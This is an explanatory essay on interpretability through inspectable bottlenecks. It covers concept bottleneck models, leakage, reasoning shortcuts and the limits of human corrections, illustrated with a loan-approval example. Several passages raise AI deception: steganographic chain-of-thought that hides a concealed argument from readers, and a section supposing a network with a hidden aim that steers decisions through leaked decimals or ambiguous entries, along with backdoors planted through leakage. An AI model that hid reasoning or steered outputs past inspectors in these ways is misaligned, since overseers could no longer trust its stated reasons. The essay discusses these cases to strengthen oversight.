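# Does routing AI decisions through inspectable steps remove opacity or only move it?

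## What an inspectable bottleneck is and what it promises

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very large number of numerical operations, and nobody can tell from those operations why it gave one answer and not another. Researchers call this opacity. Some try to decode the network after training. Others change the design so that every decision passes through an inspectable bottleneck, which is an intermediate structure that a person can read. A later stage then acts on that structure alone. The bottleneck may be a list of named concepts found in an image, a set of symbols to which traffic rules apply, a computer program, a logical formula, a plan that awaits approval, or a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer.

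In most such systems, an opaque network still produces the readable structure. A person can follow how the structure leads to the decision, but not how the network produced the structure. It is therefore unclear whether the design removes opacity or only moves it back one stage.

### Generator and executor

The part that produces the structure is the generator, g. It takes an input x and returns a readable structure s. The executor, h, takes s and returns the output y:

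s = g(x), y = h(s), and so y = h(g(x)).

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to read each small-loan applicant's file, which contains bank statements, payslips and an application form. The network fills in three facts: whether income covers the repayments, whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and whether the applicant changed jobs in the past year. The bank then applies a fixed rule that, unlike the network, is short enough to fit on an index card. The rule approves the loan if income covers the repayments and the applicant has neither missed a payment nor changed jobs, and otherwise refuses it.

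Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the scheme its standard form for image classifiers. Their prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied the same division of labour to language models: the model translates a question into a small program, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, call the general pattern "neural generation and interpretable execution", and their version gives the generator more to do. The network produces the concepts C and also the parameters W of the simple model that will act on them, afresh for each input:

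P(Y | X) = ∫ Σ P(Y | C; W) · P(C, W | X), summing over C and integrating over W.

The first factor is the readable execution and the second is the network. At the bank, the network would fill in the facts and also write the index card for each applicant. Both the facts and the card would be legible, but the same opaque network would have produced them.

The scheme works only if the executor receives nothing but s. A side channel is a path from input to output that bypasses the structure. If the bank's rule also had access to the raw file, an officer might correct one of the three facts without changing the decision, because the file had already determined it. Execution is faithful when the structure alone determines the output.

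### Reading, correcting, blocking

Such a bottleneck is appealing for oversight because a person can step in between s and y. A loan officer reads the three facts and sees that a refusal rests on a missed payment. She checks the bank statement, finds that the bank misdated a transfer, changes the entry to "no" and reruns the rule. If the file looks wrong in a way she can't fix, she stops it before anyone sends a letter. Koh and colleagues designed their models for this kind of correction. In their example, a radiologist notices that the model has labelled an X-ray artefact as a bone spur. She changes that value, and the predicted severity of the arthritis changes too. She can also change a value just to see what the model would have predicted.

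Barbiero and colleagues explain why this is much easier than understanding the whole system. They count a system as interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately predict its outputs. Checking that directly quickly becomes impractical, since a system with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible states. The loan rule has three variables and eight states, which an officer could check one by one. A file with a hundred yes-or-no entries has more than 10³⁰ states. A bottleneck helps because, once the facts are fixed, the decision depends on nothing that came before them. They call this the Markovian property of interpretability, meaning that a person can understand one step without tracing back through the earlier ones.

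This is probably the best case anyone has made for bottlenecks, but Barbiero and colleagues note that generating the concepts "requires a separate verification procedure". Koh and colleagues attach a similar condition to corrections, which make sense only to the extent that the model's predicted concepts match the true ones. They estimate the match by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data, and they don't expect a correction to mean much where that accuracy is low.

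A person can read a rule and still be wrong about what its symbols mean. Barbiero and colleagues therefore distinguish functional transparency, understanding how the variables combine, from semantic transparency, understanding what they stand for. In lecture slides that share the paper's title, Barbiero (2025) asks whether a two-symbol braking rule can be proved safe from the formula alone. It cannot, because its safety depends on what the symbols stand for. If they stand for "green light" and "ambulance", the car brakes unless the light is green, and always brakes for an ambulance. If the first symbol actually switches on for red lights, the same formula lets the car drive through them.

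### Faithful is not the same as convincing

A structure that looks right may have had nothing to do with the outcome. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. A separate text generator that has learned from human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to give that judge.

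Asking users whether an explanation was useful doesn't test whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would not show how it reached them. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. Anyone able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

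Lending law in the United States draws a comparable line. Under the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, a lender's reasons for a refusal must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

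The three-fact loan rule is faithful by construction. An engineer can confirm this by reading the rule and checking that it receives no other data. How persuasive the facts look is irrelevant. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They also expect that most explanation methods can't achieve strict, all-or-nothing faithfulness, and they prefer to measure it by degree.

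### A function of the text, or a record of the process

The word "faithful" is also ambiguous in another way, which matters more for bottlenecks. In the LessWrong post *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that experiments on language models' written reasoning mostly test whether the final answer is a function of the text alone. Readers want to know whether the text reflects the process that produced the answer, and neither property implies the other.

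A text can accurately describe the reasoning behind an answer without affecting the answer. This can happen when one reasoning process produces both the answer and an accurate record of itself. For example, an experienced loan officer might see within a minute that she must refuse an application, then write a memo giving her true reasons. The memo accurately explains her decision, even though she would have refused without it.

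Conversely, the text can mislead even when the answer depends on it and on nothing else. The post's example is steganography, which hides one message inside another. A model writes what appears to be an argument for answer A based on B, while the wording also carries a concealed argument for A based on C. The text passes the causal test because the model would not reach the answer without it, but a reader who took B for the reason would be wrong.

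A fixed executor settles only whether the output is a function of the structure, and "faithful execution" means no more than that here. Lyu and colleagues guarantee that the solver's answer follows from the program, but they write that the translation stage, where the model composes the program, is "still opaque". Showing that a structure reflects the process behind it would require knowing how the generator arrived at s, and nobody knows that for a large network. According to nostalgebraist, this is why researchers have settled for the easier test.

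The post also questions whether a complete record is reasonable to ask for, since people leave out most of what influences them when they explain a decision. That seems right. An overseer at the bank needs to know only that no influence on the network would have made her stop the file had she seen it.

### Three ways the generator can stay opaque

Leakage is information carried by a structure's symbols beyond what their names convey. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal version. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's internal representation of it, and Y the label to predict. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity tells about another. Task leakage occurs when

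I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

that is, when the representation tells more about the answer than the concept itself could. There is also leakage between concepts, where the representation of one carries more about another than the true labels would account for. If the bank's network reported "changed jobs" as a score between 0 and 1, the later decimals could encode the applicant's postcode, and an executor fitted to such scores could make use of it. Ordinary training does not rule this out. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual objective rewards a component for containing its concept and never penalises it for containing other things; in the worst case it could hold the entire input.

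Grounding is the link between a symbol and the thing in the world it is supposed to stand for. A network can get this link wrong and still give correct answers, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls a reasoning shortcut. People who write rules expect a symbol's name to fix its meaning, but a network that learns only from correct final answers can attach a different meaning to it. For example, the loan rule refuses anyone who has missed a payment or changed jobs, so a network that swapped those two labels would get every decision right but put the wrong reason on the form.

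Hidden selection is the choice of one acceptable structure over others for a reason the structure does not include. Many files allow more than one honest reading. For example, a freelancer who replaced her main client may or may not count as having changed jobs, and the network could choose the harsher reading whenever the applicant lives in a certain district. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a similar problem in text classifiers where one component selects a passage and a second predicts from that passage alone. Although the process appears to start with selection, the selector may already have reached an answer from other words and then chosen a passage that leads the predictor to it. The explanation is still accurate that the prediction came from the passage, but it omits why the passage was selected.

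These failures call for different checks. Comparing the entries with the documents would expose the swapped labels. It could miss leakage, because a score of 0.93 for someone who did change jobs is correct even if its decimals carry extra information. Hidden selection can happen even when the entries are plain yes or no and each one is defensible. To find it, someone would have to compare many files and ask why similar cases got different results.

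### Relocation, removal and what lies between

Before the bank began routing its decisions through three facts, an applicant could not find out why the system had refused them. Now the applicant can learn that the reason was a missed payment, which raises the question of why the network entered a missed payment. The bottleneck has moved the opacity if what nobody knew about the decision is now something nobody knows about how the generator made s, and has removed it if someone can check what was unknown.

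The officer can sometimes check an entry without understanding the network. She can use a bank statement to confirm whether a payment was late, and then it hardly matters how the network arrived at its entry. If the form instead contained the line "trustworthy: no", and the rule acted on it just as faithfully, the form would be equally readable. But she would have nothing to look up, because the entry would only be a name for the network's judgement.

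A bottleneck may also reduce opacity without ending it. Three yes-or-no facts give the rule only eight possible inputs, so a postcode in the file can affect the outcome only by changing one of those facts. When the documents are clear, the changed entry is false and an officer can catch it. The network still has some discretion when the documents are ambiguous, though far less than when it decided the whole case. How much discretion remains depends on what a structure can be checked against, which differs considerably between a named concept, a program, a proof and a plan.

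## Image classifiers that decide through named concepts

A list of named attributes is probably the easiest structure to check, because a person can compare it with the picture. If a classifier labels a bird's wing as red, anyone can look at the wing. Koh and colleagues built their concept bottleneck models around lists like this. Much of the later research examines whether the numbers in the list measure the attributes they are named for.

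### Birds, knees and three ways to train

Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. In the first, a network identifies a photographed bird as one of 200 species. The 11,788 photographs come from the CUB collection, and the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In the second, a network grades the severity of arthritis in a knee X-ray on a four-level scale. Its ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists use to assign the grade.

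The design requires only small changes to an ordinary image network. An engineer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, then trains each unit to match its concept. The network up to and including that layer is the generator g, and the rest is the executor h. For birds, h is a single linear layer that adds up weighted concept scores for each species. For knees, h is a small neural network, so a person can't read the rule directly and has to learn it by changing concepts and seeing how the grade responds.

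There are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits g to the images and h to the true concept labels, separately. Only at test time does h have to work with g's predictions.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits h to the scores that g actually produces, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_task(h(g(x)), y) + λ · L_concept(g(x), c). Each L measures prediction error, c stands for the true concepts, and λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle layer has no particular meaning.

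The bottleneck did little harm to accuracy. On the knee task, all three versions did at least as well as a standard network. On the bird task, the standard network got 17.5% of species wrong, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two about 24%. The bottleneck also gave some protection against irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues trained models on birds pasted onto backgrounds matched to their species, then reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network's error rose to 63%, compared with about 48% for the concept models.

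Correcting a knee concept only requires overwriting one number. Correcting a bird concept takes more work in the sequential and joint models, because h takes raw scores as input and no particular raw score means "yes". Koh and colleagues therefore set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values for a yes and the 5th for a no. They also changed related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour entry. They used recorded labels in place of a live expert's answers. On knees, supplying just two true concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

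### Telling odd from even with two useless concepts

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a concept model classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The dataset had equal numbers of odd and even digits but no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false for every image. A classifier that used the true concept labels could only guess, with a 50% chance of being right, but the model got 69% right.

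The model reports each concept as a probability, and the extra information was in the decimals. For example, a sloppy 9 might score 0.03 for "is a 4" while a round 0 scores 0.0001. Both scores mean no, but a second network that receives the numbers can tell the images apart.

An "is a 4" score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and everything else, so it places every image along a line. Mahinpei and colleagues compared that line with the direction in which the digit images differ most. The score correlated strongly with position along this direction (−0.72), and that position alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

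Earlier researchers had attributed leakage to joint training, in which errors on the task push information useful for that task into the concepts. Here the concept network finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, but it still leaked because its outputs were graded values rather than yes-or-no answers.

This makes the readable rule misleading. Someone who studied the second network would conclude that resemblance to a 4 helps determine whether a digit is odd. Mahinpei and colleagues give a medical example in which a model's score for "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and the disease have no significant correlation in the data.

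In another experiment, the task was to predict whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, where each was either positive or negative. The model had concepts for only two of them. When those two agree, they determine the answer, and when they differ, a guess is right half the time, so the true concept labels allow 75% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues also report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The true concept labels gave an AUC of 0.875, while a jointly trained model with the same two concepts reached 0.999.

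The model's two concept scores both carried information about the missing quantity. Each predicted the quantity's sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where a score without that information would give 0.5. Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model a spare unit for the missing concept, but the unit did not reliably learn it, and the two named scores still carried the extra information.

Rounding every score to yes or no does not fully solve the problem, because enough yes-or-no answers can together identify an image even if the questions mean nothing. Researchers tested this with meaningless questions. They drew random dividing planes through the space of images of 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s, and recorded which side each image fell on. A network told odd from even 56% of the time with one such answer, 73% with ten and 78% with a hundred. With graded scores for the same hundred questions, it reached 92%.

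### What a concept score is allowed to contain

To detect task leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga compares the model's version of a concept, Ĉ, with the true one, C:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

The digit experiment is an extreme case because the true concept never varies, so I(C; Y) = 0 and any accuracy above chance is leakage. The random yes-or-no questions are a less obvious case. The network received the true answers, so Ĉ and C were identical and there was no leakage by this definition. But the answers carried more information than anyone would expect from the questions.

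Almudévar and colleagues set a stricter condition. They write Z for whatever number or numbers inside the model stand for a concept C, and they require

I(Z; X | C) = 0.

Under this condition, someone who knows whether the wing really is red can learn nothing more about the picture X from the model's score. Ordinary training does not enforce this, so a score could encode the concept in its first decimal place and the pixels in the rest. The stricter condition also excludes information unrelated to the label, which the definition of task leakage ignores.

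The condition requires scores for any two birds with red wings to come from the same distribution, even if one bird is in full sun and the other is half hidden behind a leaf. A score that met the condition exactly could not indicate uncertainty about a particular picture, and that uncertainty helps a person decide which entries to check.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate them. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) propose one score for surplus information about the label and another for surplus information about the other concepts. Their simplest example has two concepts and a label that is true when either concept is true. When λ was very low, a model's values for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept. They report that their scores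 are better than earlier measures at predicting how well a model responds to corrections. The causes of leakage they list include weak concept supervision, incomplete concept lists and representations with more capacity than a concept needs.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

With real photographs, no one knows how accurately the true concepts alone should predict the class. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) estimated this by training classifiers only on the attributes that human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, while reported accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70%.

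They don't treat 37.5% as an upper limit, because a single online worker annotated each photograph, so the records contain errors, and yes-or-no labels omit shades of colour that a network can detect. But the gap is large, and part of it probably arises because Koh and colleagues cleaned the data by taking a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow photograph gets the label "black wings", even if the wings are out of view.

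These species-wide labels disagree with the annotator's record of the individual photograph in about 18% of cases. A network that predicted only what was visible in each photograph would therefore match the labels about 82% of the time. The models of Koh and colleagues match about 97%. To do this, a network has to use clues to the species and then fill in the attributes that usually go with it. The models therefore infer at least some attributes from the species, even though the attributes are supposed to explain how the models recognised it.

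Saralajew and colleagues then limited the network to small patches of the image, so that a beak score could not depend on the whole bird. The accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the human annotations support. Even then, many scores depended on the wrong part of the bird. With species-wide labels, the network used the head as a proxy for the wings, body and tail.

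They found a related problem in concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a vector but show the user only a single score for it. Covering the body part a concept referred to barely changed that concept's score, and the displayed scores were not enough to reconstruct the model's choice of species.

This kind of error is hard to catch by reading the list. If the network infers the wing entry from the head, the entry will still be right for almost every ordinary bird, so an inspector who compares entries with photographs will find few wrong entries.

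### Hard concepts and the information penalty

In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed hard concepts, which round each prediction to yes or no before it reaches the executor. Almudévar and colleagues tested an autoregressive variant, in which each concept prediction can depend on the ones before it, and their own repair, which adds a penalty during training. A small auxiliary function estimates the internal score from the true concept alone, and the penalty grows with the gap between the estimate and the actual score. For a yes-or-no concept, the estimate is +3 for yes and −3 for no, so training pulls the scores of all red wings towards the same value.

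To measure leakage, the researchers left some attributes off the concept list. They estimated how much of the uncertainty about an unlisted attribute the internal scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts already revealed. The table compares an ordinary concept model, the hard variant and the version with the strongest penalty. All figures are percentages.

| Image set | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, hard | Leakage, penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, penalty |
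|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1 | 28.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (objects) | 18.1 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 29.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

The most striking results are in the first two rows, where the task is to name an object's shape and the listed concepts carry little information about shape. The ordinary model was still right almost every time. Under either repair its accuracy fell to between 24% and 30%, so most of it must have come from leakage. Concept accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because all these models detected the listed concepts about equally well. On the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, the penalty removed very little.

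Hard concepts leave the internal scores as leaky as before but keep them from the executor. That is enough if the goal is for the decision to depend only on the listed answers. But the answers can still work as a code. In the cleaned bird data, each species has its own pattern of 112 attributes, so a network that recognises the species first can output that pattern as yeses and noes, and the executor can identify the species from it. Saralajew and colleagues therefore reject the common view that rounding prevents leakage.

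Parisini and colleagues say that models with binary concepts and independent training cannot leak, by definition. That seems too strong, because a detector's errors can carry information even when its answers are rounded to yes or no. Suppose a detector for 4s labels some sloppy 9s as 4s in a set that contains no 4s. Each "yes" is then evidence that the digit is odd, although the correct answer, which is "no" for every image, carries no such information.

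### How a model can score well and bypass its concepts

Neither repair helps if the decision does not pass through the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of artificial robot pictures. Each robot belongs to one of two invented types, and a known rule links its type to its body parts, which are the concepts. The energy-based concept bottleneck model, one of the architectures tested, was given the concepts that the rule uses. It classified 87.3% of robots correctly before any corrections, almost as many as an opaque network.

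Until someone corrects a concept, however, this model predicts the robot's type from an encoding of the picture, not from its own concept predictions. Because the label doesn't depend on those predictions, a leakage test that examined only them might find no leakage. In the bank example, the form would list three clean facts, but the decision would be based on the raw file. Almudévar and colleagues measured the internal representation and found that the same architecture retained 47.1% on Shapes3D, slightly more than an ordinary network with no concepts.

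A leakage test can also measure the wrong information. When Almudévar and colleagues applied their own penalty at its mildest setting on Shapes3D, leakage about the unlisted attributes, floor and wall colour, fell to 2.5%. The model still named every shape correctly, which it could not have done from the listed concepts alone. The concept scores evidently still carried information about shape, which the test did not measure. A low leakage score therefore means little until someone has confirmed that the decision passes through the concepts and that the test measures the information that matters.

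### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. An animal classifier with no concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles. A list is incomplete when I(Y; X | C) > 0, meaning that the image X contains information about the label Y that the concepts C do not. A model without leakage has to discard that information, and Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that people will use a much less accurate model just because it is interpretable.

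The proposal is instead to control leakage by dividing each concept's representation into a part that a correction overwrites and a residue R that it leaves unchanged. On this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the residue to hold the information about the label Y that is in the image X but missing from the concepts C, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Localisation requires the label information that a concept carries to be in the part that a correction overwrites. To encourage both, training also penalises the model's errors when every concept is set to its true value.

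Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird data with only 22 concepts. A model with those concepts and 500 extra unnamed units, trained with the new penalty, reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with the 22 concepts alone. The two models detected the concepts almost equally well.

The strict and leaky models also used the concepts in much the same way. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and found that the two models shared 4.3 of them on average. Two training runs of the strict model shared 4.5, while a version with the unnamed units but without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model should not count as interpretable if the strict one does.

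The weights suggest that the leaky model uses its named concepts sensibly, but it gained about 26 percentage points of accuracy from a side channel of 500 units that nobody can read. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts then give only a partial explanation, but replies that the strict model can explain no more and is far less accurate. That is a good answer for someone who wants help identifying birds, but a weaker one for an overseer who needs to know whether anything outside the list drove a particular decision.

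Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode spread in the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes the model's information about spread too. Localisation would prevent this by keeping that information in the residue, where the correction would not affect it. But the doctor still could not tell from the concepts that the recommendation depended on spread.

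### When corrections help and when they harm

Replacing a model's predicted concepts with the true ones can make its answers worse. Koh and colleagues found that this slightly increased the error of a knee model trained with a very low λ. The executor had learned to use the model's own version of each concept, which differed from the true values. The independently trained model did best once all ten concepts were correct, because its executor had learned from true values.

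The robot benchmark shows the difference between complete and incomplete concept lists more clearly. With the seven concepts that the hidden rule uses, the basic concept model started at 84.5% accuracy. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised it to 91.8%, above the 88% of an opaque network. Skirzyński and colleagues then gave the model a list with only six of the ten foot shapes, as annotators might plausibly write after seeing a limited sample. With this list, the model started at 77.6% and reached 85.7% with every concept corrected, still below the opaque network. Two in five test robots had a foot shape missing from the list, which correcting the listed concepts could not add.

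How much corrections help also depends on who makes them, and the corrector's average accuracy is a poor guide. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised the seven-concept model's accuracy to 88.6% with at most one correction per robot, but only to 86.0% when allowed to revise every uncertain concept. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time made the classifier slightly less accurate than it was with no help. The language model was mostly wrong about whether the robot had knees, which was the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two helpers' answers on knees alone, the results swapped as well. With concept lists that AI models had written or labelled, even true corrections usually lowered accuracy.

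Long lists of concepts create a different problem, because small error rates add up. Skirzyński and colleagues also had models judge whether a completed Sudoku board was valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The basic concept model got 97.5% of concepts right on clear images, yet about a quarter of boards had at least one wrong concept. On blurrier images, concept accuracy fell to 92.3%, and the share of boards with an error rose to 59%. Even so, when 99% accuracy was required on the clear images, the concept model could settle 80% of boards without help, compared with 3% for an opaque network.

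In practice, a person facing dozens of concepts will correct a few and leave the rest. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) studies this situation and proves that these corrections can do harm even when leakage is benign. For any given amount of error, there is a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, and correcting a concept to its true value still increases the expected error by more than that amount.

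Because the executor learns to use the concepts and the residue together, correcting a concept can make the prediction worse. Suppose a knee model often misclassifies a certain artefact as a bone spur, while its unnamed units detect the artefact. The executor may learn to lower the grade whenever those units are active, which cancels the mistake. If a radiologist then corrects "bone spur" to "no", the executor still lowers the grade, so the predicted grade is too low.

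Verghese and colleagues looked for the effect in the bird data, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. They trained the models with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty. Correcting all 50 concepts reduced the error on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some point rose above its level with no corrections. Less complete lists did worse. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that increases the error, cut that share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%.

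Most of these harms were small. The average worst increase in the loss was 0.0054 under the first penalty and 0.0004 with both. These figures average over all the test birds, though, so they do not show how much a correction can raise the loss on one picture. Even with both penalties, an overseer who corrects a few entries can't assume that every true correction improves the answer.

### Room for a hidden aim

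In all these experiments, leakage came from ordinary training, and none of the networks had an aim that its designers had not given it. But a network with such an aim could use the same kinds of leakage. Graded scores would give it the most room to do so, since it could use the decimals to steer the executor while every score still rounded to the right answer. Parisini and colleagues cite research showing that leakage can help an attacker plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model produce an output the attacker has chosen.

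Yes-or-no concepts leave the network less room to steer the decision. It can change the decision only by changing an entry, and a person can spot a false entry when the picture clearly shows the feature. But if a bird's tail is out of view, the photograph contradicts neither answer, and the cleaned bird data already train networks to fill in parts that are not visible. A network could steer the decision towards a species by choosing the tail entry that favours it, and the executor would use that entry like any other.

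An inspector can limit this freedom without understanding the network. They can add an "unknown" option and accept only that answer for parts that are out of view. They can also use the covering test that Saralajew and colleagues used, hiding a visible tail in a picture to see whether the tail score changes. If the score barely changes, the network is basing its tail entry on something other than the tail, even if the entry is correct.

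## Concept layers named or labelled by other AI models

The models described so far learned their concepts from pictures in which people had marked the concepts shown. Labelling 112 attributes in each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million yes-or-no answers. Online workers can supply those, but marking bone spurs on X-rays takes a radiologist's time, and adding a concept later means going back over every picture. Few tasks have such labels, so many newer systems get them from other AI models.

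### How a machine fills in the list

In a label-free concept model, a design that Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2023, one AI model writes the list and another applies it. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, break the process into steps. An engineer asks a language model such as GPT-3 which features would help to recognise each class. For a stop sign, it might list a red surface and eight sides. A vision-language model, which has learned from pictures with captions, then scores how well each description fits each training picture. The usual choice is CLIP, which converts the picture x and the description tⱼ into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are:

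cⱼ = sim(E_image(x), E_text(tⱼ)).

These scores replace the human labels for concepts, though people still supply the class labels. A concept layer learns to reproduce the scores, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from a small number of concepts. Some versions replace CLIP with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a written description. This gives yes-or-no labels and a box around each detected object.

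A post-hoc model starts from a trained network. The engineer freezes the network and takes its activations f(x), the internal numbers it computes for a picture x. A small added layer π turns these into scores for concepts such as "striped", and a new classifier h predicts the class from the scores, so the whole model is h(π(f(x))). The examples used to train π can come from a separate collection of labelled images or from a vision-language model.

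MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a method that finds concepts in a trained classifier and then names them. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a network's activations from a few active units at a time, picks out features the classifier has learned. A language model that also accepts images describes each feature in plain words and labels the images that show it. The researchers train a concept layer on those labels and limit it to five concepts per prediction. Their models identified bird species and skin lesions more accurately than other concept models, but less accurately than opaque networks. However, a doctor can't specify in advance which concepts she wants to check.

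### Machine labels against expert labels

Debole and colleagues tested whether machine labels are good enough to replace expert ones. They gave every model the same expert-approved list of concepts, so any difference would come from the labelling. The tasks were to spot a red pill-shaped object in the rendered scenes of Shapes3D, predict celebrities' recorded gender from 39 facial attributes, and name bird species.

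Label quality varied widely. On birds, Grounding DINO found 90% of the concepts present, and 97% of the concepts it reported were actually there. On faces, no labeller reached 70% on either measure. On Shapes3D, CLIP was the best overall at barely 30% on both, even though the concepts were mostly plain colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes were too unlike the photographs these models were trained on.

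The next table shows results for concept models trained on the labels. F1 measures success on the final task, with 1 as a perfect score. Leakage ranges from 0 (none) to 1.

| Images | Source of concept labels | Task (F1) | Concepts (AUC) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3D | CLIP (label-free) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes3D | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
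| Faces | Experts | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP (label-free) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Experts | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP (label-free) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Random scores would normally give an AUC of 0.5, so values such as 0.25 are hard to interpret on their own. The gaps between expert and machine labels are more informative. On faces, both machine-labelled models beat the expert-labelled one at the task but did far worse on the concepts. An engineer who looked only at task scores would have chosen the models with the least accurate explanations. Machine labels did not always increase leakage, since the expert-labelled model leaked the most on birds.

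The labellers in this study were small by current standards. Debole and colleagues think larger ones might do better, but note that using them makes labelling much more expensive.

### Accurate answers from meaningless concepts

Many of these models can do without meaningful concepts altogether. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to simple algebra. A label-free model usually multiplies the activations by one matrix to get concept scores, and multiplies those by another to get class scores:

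W_f · (W_c · f(x)) = W · f(x).

The two matrices combine into one, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier on the original network, whatever the middle numbers are called. When Tapli and colleagues used random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as the concepts, the models still classified more than 85% of pictures correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. For one photograph, the top concept in the explanation was "jurisprudentes".

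The proposed remedy is to put a non-linear step inside the part that computes the concepts, so the matrices no longer combine. The model then scored 85.5% with relevant concepts and about 25 percentage points lower with nonsense ones, which is still roughly 60%, where guessing would get 1%. So the change makes the names matter more, but meaningless scores can still encode information the model uses to answer.

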